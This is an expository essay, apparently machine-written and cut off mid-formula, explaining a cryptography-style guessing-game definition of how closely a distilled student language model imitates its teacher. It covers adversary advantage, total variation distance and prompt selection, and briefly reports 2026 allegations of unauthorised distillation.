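# Behavioural indistinguishability: defining how close a student model is to its teacher by a game against bounded adversaries

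## Why similar answers do not show that two models behave alike

Behavioural indistinguishability defines how closely one AI model imitates another. An adversary, which can be any procedure, reads answers and guesses which of the two models wrote them. The less its guesses beat chance, the closer the imitation. Hasan (2026) worked out the definition for large language models in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*. Its form comes from cryptography, where researchers define a scheme's security by how well an attacker can do in a similar guessing game.

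The two models usually stand in a particular relation. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher tends to be large and costly to run, the student small and cheap. In black-box distillation the developers have only the prompts they sent and the text that came back. They have no access to the teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to the probabilities behind its text. They pick prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, record the teacher's answers, and so build a training set

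$$Q_n = \{(x_i, T(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{n}.$$

Then they adjust the student's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in Q_n} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Every token (a word or a piece of one) in the teacher's text has the same weight in this sum, whether it belongs to a greeting or to a safety warning. A student can therefore greatly reduce the sum and still get rare but important passages wrong.

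### One prompt, many possible answers

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model computes again with the new token added, until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. A model's behaviour on a prompt is a distribution over answers, and a recorded answer $T(x)$ is one draw from it.

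Developers can narrow the distribution by lowering a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $\tau$ it has

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0.2, the first token's probability is 0.97. Hasan generates answers at low temperature and keeps the settings the same for teacher and student as far as possible, to reduce variation from sampling alone.

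This has a drawback that Hasan does not discuss. The result of a comparison at one temperature may not hold at another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single token decides whether an answer ends with a caution. At temperature 1, the teacher adds the caution 90% of the time and the student 60%. At temperature 0.1, both add it more than 98% of the time, so a large difference almost disappears. If the rates at temperature 1 are instead 55% and 45%, they become 88% and 12% at temperature 0.1, so a small difference becomes a large one.

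### What the usual scores measure

Evaluators commonly compare a student's answers with the teacher's by one of a few scores. One uses sentence embeddings: an encoder, itself a trained model, turns each answer into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

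which is 1 when they point the same way. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or short word sequences that two texts share. Agreement scores are cruder. They give each answer a label, such as "refused" or "used bullet points", and count how often the labels match.

Hasan writes all of these as one quantity, the average discrepancy

$$\mathcal{E}_P(T,S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\Delta(T(x), S(x))\big].$$

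Here $P$ is the source of the prompts, $\Delta$ is any non-negative measure of how far two answers differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity, a low average means high semantic similarity. If $\Delta$ is 1 when only one model refuses and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of prompts on which the models disagree about refusing. The average reflects only the differences that $\Delta$ measures, and averaging can hide some of those.

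Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen helps with a headache. The teacher answers, "Yes, ibuprofen usually eases a headache within an hour. Take one 200 mg tablet with food, and wait at least six hours before taking another. Avoid it if you take blood thinners." The student gives only the first two sentences, word for word. The answers share 25 of the teacher's 32 words, and a standard overlap score (twice the shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts) is 0.88. Both models answered in plain prose, so they also agree on refusal and format. A sentence encoder would very probably place the two texts close together, since they have the same topic and nearly the same wording. Despite these similarities, the student's answer omits the warning that a patient on blood thinners most needs.

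Averaging then hides the omission. Suppose the student drops a caution in this way on 50 prompts out of 1,000 and has an overlap of 0.95 on the others. Its mean overlap is 0.946, compared with 0.950 for a student without the defect, and nobody would investigate a gap that small.

Word overlap can also make two models seem less alike than they are. A student that rewords all of its teacher's answers will have low overlap with them, even if it refuses, warns and recommends a doctor in exactly the same cases.

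One repair is to add scores for cautions, privacy warnings and advice to see a professional, as Hasan proposes. These scores are useful, but each measures only a difference that somebody thought of beforehand, and a student trained on thousands of answers can differ from its teacher in ways that nobody listed.

Similarity scores also have no fixed value for a perfect copy. Suppose a teacher refuses a certain borderline request in 70% of draws. An exact copy of the teacher, sampled independently, will match the teacher's choice with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A student that *always* refuses will match it with probability 0.70, and so gets a higher agreement score than the perfect copy. (This calculation, like the overlap figures above, is not in Hasan's preprint.) Low-temperature decoding reduces the problem, because both models then nearly always give their most probable answer,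 but it does so by changing the behaviour being compared. One of Hasan's distilled students has a mean cosine of 0.862, which is hard to interpret without knowing what two separate runs of the teacher would score against each other. At low temperature, differences between the student and the teacher probably account for most of the shortfall from 1, but the score alone does not establish this.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

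Security researchers faced a version of this problem before chatbots were common, when they studied model extraction, in which an attacker who can only query a model tries to copy it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts the attacker's possible goals by how exact the copy has to be. The models it studies are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes.

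They first set aside the goal of recovering the very same weights. In the common type of network they studied, one can multiply the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive number $c$, divide the weights going out by $c$, and leave every output unchanged. Many different networks therefore behave identically, and no amount of querying can tell an attacker which of them sits behind the interface. What remains is behaviour, and Jagielski and colleagues define three degrees of closeness in it. With $T$ for the original and $S$ for the copy:

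- **Task accuracy** is the probability that the copy is right, $\Pr[S(x) = y]$, where $y$ is the true label of input $x$.
- **Fidelity** is the probability that the copy agrees with the original on inputs from a chosen distribution. In their experiments this means agreement on the most probable class, $\Pr[S(x) = T(x)]$.
- **Functional equivalence** requires $S(x) = T(x)$ for every possible input, with the full output and not only the top class in agreement.

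*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is measured against the true labels, from its fidelity, which is measured against the original model's outputs. The two goals conflict when the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. Accuracy is enough for an attacker who wants a working product, but one who wants to use the copy to prepare an attack on the original, for example by searching for inputs that fool the copy, needs fidelity.

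Accuracy misses the most differences between models. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs may make their mistakes on entirely different inputs, in which case they agree on only 80%. Accuracy misses even more between chatbots, because a benchmark that marks only the final answer doesn't measure tone, warnings or refusals.

Fidelity closes part of that gap, but only for the features its similarity function covers and the inputs someone chose to test. Agreement on the top class does not measure how confident the two models are, and some privacy attacks exploit that confidence. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the same models looked like close or poor copies of each other depending on the inputs. The researchers trained classifiers repeatedly on the same labelled pictures of clothing, changing only the random elements of training, and measured how often the resulting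 models agreed. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on pictures altered to provoke errors, and 60.2% on random noise. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the training data raised the figure for ordinary pictures only to 93.7%. These were small image classifiers, and the percentages do not carry over to language models.

Functional equivalence rules out every behavioural difference, but hardly anyone can verify it. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights in hand, so no known method does it efficiently in general. It can be even harder with queries alone. They construct small networks whose output is zero except in a tiny corner of the input space, so that finding the exception takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take and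 the network is $3k$ units wide. For image data with 256 values per pixel, a network only nine units wide can require about 17 million queries.

Later work relaxed the condition. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functional equivalence, under which the two outputs must lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other on all but a fraction $\delta$ of a stated set of inputs. This works well when outputs are numbers, but two paragraphs of English have no natural distance between them. Applying the definition to a chatbot therefore requires choosing a $\Delta$, which raises all the difficulties described in the previous section. The strict version is also unsuitable, because a student fails it by writing "do not" where its teacher writes "don't". Hasan rejects exact equality as a standard for distillation for this reason.

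### Who needs a better measure

Most distillation is by firms compressing their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists their reasons in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation: small models can run on a phone or laptop, answer faster and cost less per query. A firm that has spent months testing a large model for safety would like to rely on those results when it ships the small one, but it can do so only as far as the two behave alike. The main risk the brief describes is that outsiders who distil a model may reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. The ibuprofen example suggests that training can create the same risk when a firm distils its own model.

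Developers who suspect others of copying their models also have an interest, and in 2026 some made public accusations. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleged that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had run over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused seven China-based laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI also complained, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, of an effort to extract its models' concealed reasoning, which it considers consistent with unauthorised distillation. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI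 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI named Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models by distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The claims of copying remain allegations. Anthropic says that it traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and similar records, which are evidence of who sent the queries, not of how closely any resulting model behaves like Claude. Whether close behaviour could ever prove distillation is a separate question.

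Some people who build students already use a more direct test than similarity. The Forum's brief describes a method in which developers train a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and then adjust the student until the discriminator fails. Hasan turns the same contest into a measurement, in which someone sends prompts, reads the answers, and tries to tell which model wrote them. This needs no list of features drawn up in advance. Unlike similarity scores, it also has a fixed reference point, because nobody can do better than guess when the student is a perfect copy of the teacher and uses the same sampling settings.

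## The distinguishing game and the adversary's advantage

Cryptographers now define security by a guessing game. Before 1982, according to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), they designed schemes and attacked them, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Then two students at Berkeley, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, defined what an encryption scheme should achieve and proved that their own scheme achieved it if a certain problem in number theory is as hard as it appears.

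### Secrecy as a guessing game

In 1982, public-key encryption relied on functions that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, objected that an eavesdropper who cannot recover a whole message may still learn something about it. They compared such encryption to a handkerchief over the face, which hides a stranger's identity but not their height or hair colour. When two people play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards, a partial leak that reveals only the suits is enough to spoil the game.

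Their remedy was to measure how much the encrypted text helps a guesser. For any yes-or-no question about the message, let $p$ be the probability of the likelier answer. Someone who hasn't seen the encrypted text can be right with probability $p$ by always giving that answer. An eavesdropper has an $\varepsilon$ advantage if they can use the encrypted text to answer correctly with probability greater than $p + \varepsilon$. The scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if no eavesdropper has such an advantage on any question whose answer is easy to compute from the message.

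Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, added a second definition that is closer to Hasan's. One program searches for two messages whose encryptions can be told apart. Another program receives an encryption of one of them and outputs 0 or 1. The scheme is secure if no search program of reasonable size can find two messages for which the second program outputs 1 at noticeably different rates. This is nearly Hasan's game if we replace the two messages with two language models and the encrypted text with the models' answers.

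Rogaway holds that a cryptographic definition must specify what the adversary may do and what counts as success. He also thinks these definitions are useful even without theorems, because people who share one can say exactly what they are claiming and more easily see where a claim fails. His best example is an encryption mode that the US National Security Agency released, meant to keep messages both private and authentic. Rogaway knew the formal definition of that goal and broke the mode in less than a day.

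This view of definitions suits Hasan's case, because Hasan proves no theorem about any language model. A cryptographer would normally show that winning the game is at least as hard as solving a famous unsolved problem. Hasan instead measures how often particular adversaries win.

Rogaway also describes two ways to judge from an adversary's advantage whether a scheme is secure. The older, asymptotic approach calls a scheme secure if every adversary whose running time grows only polynomially with the key length has an advantage that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. The concrete approach, which he and Mihir Bellare popularised, states the advantage for given resources and leaves the user to decide how large an advantage is acceptable. Hasan's definition is concrete and gives numbers for the queries, the computation and the tolerated advantage. An asymptotic definition would hardly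 fit, since a trained student has no key length to increase.

### The rules

The game has two players. The challenger has access to both models. The adversary may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and it has a limit of $q$ prompts and a limit $t$ on its computation. Hasan sets out four steps:

1. The challenger tosses a fair coin and hides the result, a bit $b$.
2. The adversary submits up to $q$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_q$. It may fix them all in advance or choose each one after reading the earlier answers.
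3. The challenger answers every prompt with the same model: the teacher if the coin gave 0, the student if it gave 1.
4. The adversary outputs a guess $b'$, and wins if $b' = b$.

Cryptographers call the hidden model an oracle, meaning something one can question but not look inside. A single coin toss decides which model answers for the whole game, so evidence can accumulate across answers. A habit that gives only a faint hint in one answer can give a strong one over fifty. If the challenger tossed again before each prompt, the fifty answers would come from a mixture of the two models, and there would be no single model for the adversary to identify.

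The coin also has to be fair, or 1/2 would be the wrong baseline. If the challenger picked the teacher in 90% of games, an adversary could win 90% of them by always guessing "teacher" without reading anything.

The adversary receives only text, so it cannot use signals such as response times, which in practice might easily reveal a smaller model. Because $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ depend only on the current prompt, the game covers a conversation only if the adversary includes the earlier turns in its next prompt.

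However, the rules allow the adversary to learn a great deal before the game begins, for example by studying thousands of answers correctly labelled with the model that produced them. Hasan's classifiers are trained this way, and the effort of training them counts towards $t$.

### What the probability averages over

The adversary's score depends on $\Pr[b' = b]$, the probability that it guesses correctly. This probability is over the coin, the random choice of tokens in a model's answers, the prompts, and any random choices the adversary makes.

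The adversary's probability of winning is an average over prompts, so students that differ from their teachers in very different ways can produce the same value. An adversary that wins 60% of games may have a 60% chance on every prompt, in which case the student differs slightly from its teacher everywhere. Or the adversary may be certain on one prompt in five and have to guess on the rest, since $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, in which case the student differs unmistakably on those prompts where the adversary is certain.

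The two models stay fixed. Retraining the student from a different random start produces a new $S$, and a low advantage against the old one doesn't guarantee a low advantage against the new one. This is worth taking seriously because Jagielski and colleagues' retrained image classifiers often disagreed with each other on unusual pictures.

### The advantage and its two scales

Hasan defines the advantage of an adversary $\mathcal{A}$ as the distance between its success rate and that of a coin toss:

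$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}) = \left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

An adversary that wins 60% of games has an advantage of 0.10, out of a maximum of 0.50. An adversary that wins 40% also has an advantage of 0.10. It detects a real difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing its guesses would raise its win rate to 60%.

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to work with. Let $r_S$ be the rate at which the adversary says "student" when the student is answering, and $r_T$ the rate at which it says "student" when the teacher is answering. It is right with probability $r_S$ in the first case and $1 - r_T$ in the second. Each case has probability 1/2, so

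$$\Pr[b' = b] = \tfrac{1}{2} r_S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r_T) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_S - r_T),$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|r_S - r_T|.$$

An adversary's advantage depends on whether its verdict changes with the model. One that always answers "student" identifies the student every time, but it gives the same answer for the teacher, so $r_S = r_T = 1$ and its advantage is zero.

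The formula also shows that adversaries with the same advantage can make quite different errors. The advantage is 0.10 both when $r_S = 0.6$ and $r_T = 0.4$ and when $r_S = 0.2$ and $r_T = 0$. The second adversary fails to recognise the student four times out of five but never mistakes the teacher for the student. Someone who wanted to act on single verdicts would much prefer the second adversary, but would need both rates to tell the two apart.

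Many authors leave out the factor of 1/2 and call the difference $r_S - r_T$ the advantage. Goldwasser and Micali compare two such rates in their 1984 paper, and Rogaway does so in 2004. In *An Obsession with Definitions*, Rogaway (2019) writes $2\Pr[b' = b] - 1$, which gives the same number, and describes this as the usual rescaling. On that scale a perfect adversary scores 1 and a success rate of 60% gives 0.20. Hasan's figures are therefore half as large as they would be in much of the cryptographic literature, so comparing them with figures from elsewhere requires checking the scale first. Some authors also omit the absolute value. A negative advantage then means, as Rogaway puts it, that the adversary should swap its two answers.

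### One prompt and one cue

Suppose, as an invented example, that the adversary may send a single prompt. It knows that the teacher opens its answer to this prompt with "Certainly" 70% of the time and the student 50% of the time, and it looks at nothing else. The obvious rule is to say "teacher" after "Certainly" and "student" after any other opening. This rule is right in 70% of the games in which the teacher answers and in 50% of those in which the student does. Overall it wins

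$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50) = 0.60$$

of the games, an advantage of 0.10. The second form of the definition gives the same result: the adversary says "student" to 50% of the student's answers and 30% of the teacher's, and half the difference is 0.10.

No other rule based on this cue does better. Of the three other fixed rules, always saying "teacher" and always saying "student" each win half the games, and the reverse of the obvious rule wins 40%. Choosing among all four at random wins between 40% and 60%.

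The adversary has an advantage of 0.10 from one answer here, even though each verdict it could give is doubtful. After "Certainly", the probability that it is facing the teacher is $0.70/(0.70 + 0.50)$, or about 58%. After any other opening, the probability that it is facing the student is $0.50/(0.30 + 0.50)$, or about 63%.

A more attentive adversary may win more often. Let it also notice whether the answer uses bullet points, and suppose that the two models produce the four possible combinations at these rates:

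| Answer | Teacher | Student | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly", bullet points | 50% | 20% | teacher |
| "Certainly", plain prose | 20% | 30% | student |
| Other opening, bullet points | 5% | 20% | student |
| Other opening, plain prose | 25% | 30% | student |

The openings still occur at 70% and 50%. But the adversary's best strategy is now to say "teacher" only after the first combination. It is then right in 50% of games against the teacher and 80% of games against the student, so it wins 65% of all games, an advantage of 0.15. If it had used only bullet points, its advantage would have been 0.075.

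### The best possible guess after one answer

We can keep dividing the answers more finely until every possible text has its own row. The adversary then uses all the information in a single answer, and no rule does better than naming the model more likely to write each text.

Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, gives the general proof. For a fixed prompt, let $p_T(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student write the text $y$, and let $\alpha(y)$ be the probability that the adversary says "student" on reading it. Then

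$$r_S - r_T = \sum_y \alpha(y)\,\big(p_S(y) - p_T(y)\big).$$

The adversary can choose each $\alpha(y)$ freely between 0 and 1. To make the sum as large as possible, it should set $\alpha(y) = 1$ wherever the student is the likelier author, so that every positive term counts in full, and $\alpha(y) = 0$ everywhere else. What is left is the sum of the positive differences, which mathematicians call the total variation distance between the two distributions:

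$$d_{TV}(p_T, p_S) = \sum_{y:\,p_S(y) > p_T(y)} \big(p_S(y) - p_T(y)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_S(y) - p_T(y)|.$$

The second equality holds because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the student's surplus on some texts must equal its deficit on the others. The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one event, such as "the answer opens with 'Certainly' and has bullet points". It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for models that never write the same text. Karpman uses the scale from 0 to 1, on which the best advantage equals the distance. On Hasan's scale it is half of that:

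$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{TV}(p_T, p_S).$$

The distance over the four combinations in the table is 0.30, all of it from the first row. The adversary's advantage of 0.15 is half that distance. When the prompt is drawn at random from $P$ instead of being fixed, the best advantage is half the average distance over prompts. An adversary that can choose its own prompt may do better.

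Even a crude adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the average distance between the two models. If its true win rate in one-prompt games is 60%, the distance is at least 0.20. If it wins only half the games, the distance may still be large, because a better adversary may exist.

Karpman points out that the best rule requires complete knowledge of both distributions, and that its running time and memory may be exponential in the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, too many to list with their probabilities. But an adversary with both language models' weights needs only the probability each model gives to the one answer it received. It can run that answer through each model, multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens under the sampling settings in use, and name the model with the larger product. Hasan's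 teachers and students are openly available, so someone could run this test on them. Hasan's classifiers read only text and may do much worse than this test.

There is a further difficulty, which Hasan does not raise, with using the distance itself as a standard for distillation. Near temperature zero, where each model has practically one answer per prompt, a single "don't" in place of "do not" brings the distance on that prompt close to 1, and an adversary that knows both answers wins nearly every time. In the limit, the best advantage on random prompts is

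$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_{x \sim P}[T(x) \neq S(x)],$$

so the standard would be word-for-word equality again, which Hasan rejects. Only limits on what the adversary knows and can compute keep the definition from collapsing into it.

### Why the game needs no list of features

A designer of similarity scores has to decide in advance which differences to measure. Cryptographers faced the same problem when defining secrecy. In *Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway argue that preventing an eavesdropper from recovering the key is not enough, because the eavesdropper may be able to read messages without it. Preventing the recovery of whole messages is not enough either, because partial information can also be revealing. Suppose an investor sends a broker a string of bits, one for each stock, with 1 for "buy". An eavesdropper who learns only the first bit knows whether the investor is buying the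 first stock, and one who learns only the sum knows how many stocks the investor is buying. Bellare and Rogaway conclude that there is "an infinite list of insecurity properties", and that no one can define security by ruling them out one at a time.

Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions show how a game avoids this problem. In their 1984 paper, they prove that if no efficient program can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, then no efficient program can learn anything about a message from its encryption. This is because a program that could extract some fact would give different outputs for messages that differ in that fact, and so could tell their encryptions apart. A single test therefore covers every leak an efficient program could exploit, including those nobody has thought of.

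The same reasoning applies to a teacher and a student. For any feature of an answer that a program can check, such as a caution or a favourite opening, there is an adversary that checks only that feature. If the feature appears in 70% of one model's answers and 50% of the other's, that adversary has an advantage of 0.10. So if no adversary in some class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then no yes-or-no feature that the class can check in a single answer differs in frequency between the two models by more than $2\varepsilon$, including features that nobody has identified.

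The game can also reveal differences in how features combine. Suppose the teacher and the student each open with "Certainly" in half their answers to a prompt and use bullet points in half. The teacher uses bullet points only in answers that open with "Certainly", and the student uses them only in answers that don't. Independent answers from the two models agree on the opening 50% of the time and on bullet points 50% of the time. Two independent answers from the teacher would agree just as often, so both agreement scores are the same as for a perfect copy. An adversary that checks the opening and the layout together can always identify the model from one answer. An evaluator could add a score for the combination, but would first have to suspect that it matters, and 20 yes-or-no features form 190 pairs.

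A drawback of the game is that it doesn't weight differences by their importance. Someone who designs a similarity score can give a missing drug warning a hundred times the weight of a missing comma. In the game, if one student leaves out a warning in 20% of its answers and another leaves out a comma in 20% of its answers, and the teacher never leaves out either, an adversary that knows what to look for has an advantage of 0.10 against both students.

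## Which prompts are asked, and how many

The definition in Hasan's preprint doesn't fully specify how the adversary gets its prompts. Hasan describes them as "drawn from, or selected with respect to" the prompt distribution $P$, and lets the adversary either fix them in advance or adapt them to earlier answers. "Drawn from" means drawn at random, but "selected with respect to" could mean picking freely among the prompts that $P$ can produce or writing new ones in the same style. Hasan doesn't say which.

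The difference matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student copies its teacher exactly except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives an answer the teacher never gives. An adversary with one random prompt wins

$$0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.5 = 0.50005$$

of its games, an advantage of 0.00005. An adversary that knows the prompt and may choose it wins every game.

Testing on random prompts measures the average difference between the models, with common prompts counting for more than rare ones, while letting the adversary choose prompts measures the largest difference it can find. A firm that wants to know whether customers will notice a cheaper model needs the average over prompts like those its customers send, but it needs the worst case if it fears that someone will hunt for the one request on which the student drops a safeguard. When the adversary chooses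 the prompts, their frequencies in $P$ no longer matter, and if it may write any prompt at all, the definition no longer depends on $P$.

### Weak and ordinary pseudorandom functions

Cryptographers have separate names for these two standards. A pseudorandom function $F_k$ uses a secret key $k$ to map an input of, say, 128 bits to an output of 128 bits. To anyone without the key, its outputs should look like entries in a table filled in by coin tosses. In the corresponding game, the challenger uses either $F_k$ or such a table, and the adversary sees pairs of inputs and outputs and guesses which one produced them. $F_k$ is an ordinary pseudorandom function if the adversary can't win even when it chooses the inputs, and a *weak* pseudorandom function if the adversary can't win when the challenger draws the inputs at random.

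Every ordinary pseudorandom function is also a weak one, but the reverse is false. For example, suppose a pseudorandom function is changed so that $F_k(0) = 0$ for every key. It is still weakly pseudorandom, because $q$ random inputs include 0 with probability at most $q/2^{128}$. But an adversary that chooses its inputs can ask for $F_k(0)$ and almost always tell the function from a random one. A less contrived example is $F_k(x) = x^k$, which in certain mathematical groups looks random on random inputs, under a standard assumption. An adversary that chooses its inputs can submit $x$ and $x^2$ and check whether the second output is the square of the first.

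An adversary can do better still by adapting to earlier answers. If we change the function so that $F_k(0)$ is a random-looking value $s$ that depends on the key, and $F_k(s) = 0$, an adversary that must choose all its inputs in advance would have to guess $s$, but an adaptive one can submit 0, receive $s$ and submit that next. With a language model, an adversary might notice an odd phrase in one answer and write its next prompts to bring the phrase out again.

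Hasan leaves adaptive adversaries to future work, and none of the prompts in the preprint's tests were chosen to expose the student. The results are therefore evidence about average behaviour on one set of prompts, which is the counterpart of weak pseudorandomness.

### Trivial wins

An adversary that writes its own prompts can ask, "Which model are you?" If the teacher and the student each give their own name, the adversary can tell them apart with one question, but the result doesn't show how well the student imitates the teacher. The developer may even want the student to give its own name. The same problem arises if the adversary asks for the model's knowledge cut-off (the date its training data ends) or sends a document too long for the student to read.

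In practice, the name a model gives is an unreliable clue to which model it is. Two models from one family may both give the family's name, and a student may have learned its teacher's name from the teacher's answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, consider such questions an inaccurate check of a model's identity because they miss differences in size, version and numerical precision. None of the ten categories in Hasan's prompt suite concerns the model itself, so the problem rarely arises with random prompts from it.

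Some easy wins reveal a failure of imitation. If the teacher can solve a hard equation and the student can't, an adversary wins with one question by asking for the solution. A developer can dismiss that win if they promised only a similar tone, but not if they promised equal ability. Deciding which wins are trivial therefore requires stating what the student was meant to copy.

### Indistinguishability up to correctness

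Cryptographers run into trivial wins as well. Suppose an adversary can ask a challenger to encrypt messages and to decrypt encrypted texts. In the real game, the challenger encrypts whatever the adversary sends. In the ideal game, it encrypts a string of zeros instead. The scheme hides messages well if the adversary can't tell the two games apart. But the adversary can send a message and then ask for the decryption of the encrypted text it gets back. It receives its own message in the real game and zeros in the ideal one. This attack defeats every scheme, because a working scheme must decrypt correctly.

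The usual remedy is to forbid such questions or to disqualify an adversary that asks them. Rogaway and Zhang (2018), in *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions*, point out that people make mistakes when they write these exceptions by hand. Four versions of the standard definition for public-key encryption were in circulation, and only two were equivalent. A definition for encrypted message streams had to be adjusted by its designers about a year after publication.

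Rogaway and Zhang derive the exceptions from the correctness requirement. They call a reply fixed if every correct scheme would have to give it, given the questions and answers so far. When the adversary asks a question whose reply is fixed, the oracle in both the real and the ideal game returns a blank symbol and stays silent for the rest of the game. This removes only the wins that correctness forces. They call the result "indistinguishability up to correctness".

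The method works only if the adversary can compute for itself whether a reply is fixed, because otherwise the oracle's silence gives it new information. Rogaway and Zhang sketch a game in which the oracle first publishes scrambled versions of two secrets. On the next question, the oracle picks one of the secrets at random and would normally reply with a single bit about it that nobody can feasibly compute from the scrambled version. If this bit is the same for both secrets, the reply is fixed and the oracle stays silent instead. The adversary then learns that the two bits agree, which it could not have worked out for itself.

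Hasan cites this paper but does not adopt the device. A counterpart for language models would first need a written specification of how the student should differ from the teacher, such as by giving its own name, because a chatbot doesn't come with a correctness requirement as an encryption scheme does. The definition of a fixed reply would also have to change, since "I'm Qwen" and "My name is Qwen" are equally correct. One possibility is to silence any prompt for which the specification requires an answer from the student that it forbids from the teacher. Even then, language models follow specifications only most of the time, and Rogaway and Zhang's definitions exclude requirements that hold only with high probability.

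The challenger would have to use only the prompt to decide whether to blank an answer. Suppose it instead blanks every answer that contains a model's name, and the teacher mentions its name in 5% of answers and the student in 1%. The blanks alone then give the adversary an advantage of 0.02. A rule based on prompts avoids this leak, but the adversary can easily get around it, for example by asking for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the maker's name.

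Rogaway and Zhang note that silencing too little is safe. The same should hold for models, because leaving out a permitted difference only makes the student look worse than it is. Silencing too much is dangerous, because a developer who listed refusals among the permitted differences could call a student indistinguishable from its teacher even if the student had none of the teacher's safeguards.

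### How advantage grows with the number of answers

One of Hasan's trained classifiers, given a single answer from either the Qwen teacher or its distilled student, names the right model 59.8% of the time. Suppose it judges several answers from the same hidden model and goes with the majority of its verdicts:

| Answers judged | Games won | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 0.098 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.18 |
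| 25 | 84% | 0.34 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.48 |

Hasan does not make this calculation, which assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on both models and that its errors are independent of one another.

Independence is a reasonable assumption if the challenger draws each prompt separately from $P$ and samples a new answer each time. It fails if the adversary repeats one prompt near temperature zero, because the model gives the same answer again, which adds no information.

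The assumption that the classifier is equally accurate on both models' answers is less safe. A classifier could also reach 59.8% accuracy by labelling 85% of the student's answers and 65.4% of the teacher's as "student". The majority of 101 verdicts would then nearly always be "student", whichever model was answering, and the adversary would win only about half its games. If it instead answered "student" only when at least 77 of the 101 verdicts were "student", it would win about 99%. Additional verdicts therefore still provide useful information, but the adversary has to know the classifier's two error rates to choose the right threshold.

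When the classifier is equally accurate on both models and its one-answer advantage $a$ is small, a majority vote over $q$ answers wins with a probability of roughly

$$\Phi(2a\sqrt{q}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Halving $a$ therefore quadruples the number of answers the adversary needs. To win 95% of games it needs about 70 answers if $a$ is 0.098 and about 6,800 if $a$ is 0.01. A business that sends a model thousands of requests a day collects that many quickly.

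The adversary's win rate can grow much faster with the number of prompts if the difference between student and teacher is concentrated in a few of them. An adversary with a 60% chance of being right on every prompt wins about 85% of games by taking a majority vote over 25 answers. Another adversary is certain on one prompt in five and guesses on the rest, so it also wins 60% of one-prompt games. With 25 prompts, it has to guess only if none of them reveals the difference, which has probability $0.8^{25}$, or about 0.4%, so it wins 99.8% of games.

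### An upper bound on the growth

There is a limit to how fast the advantage can grow. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the largest advantage that any adversary in a class can have with one prompt. With $q$ prompts, an adversary's advantage is at most

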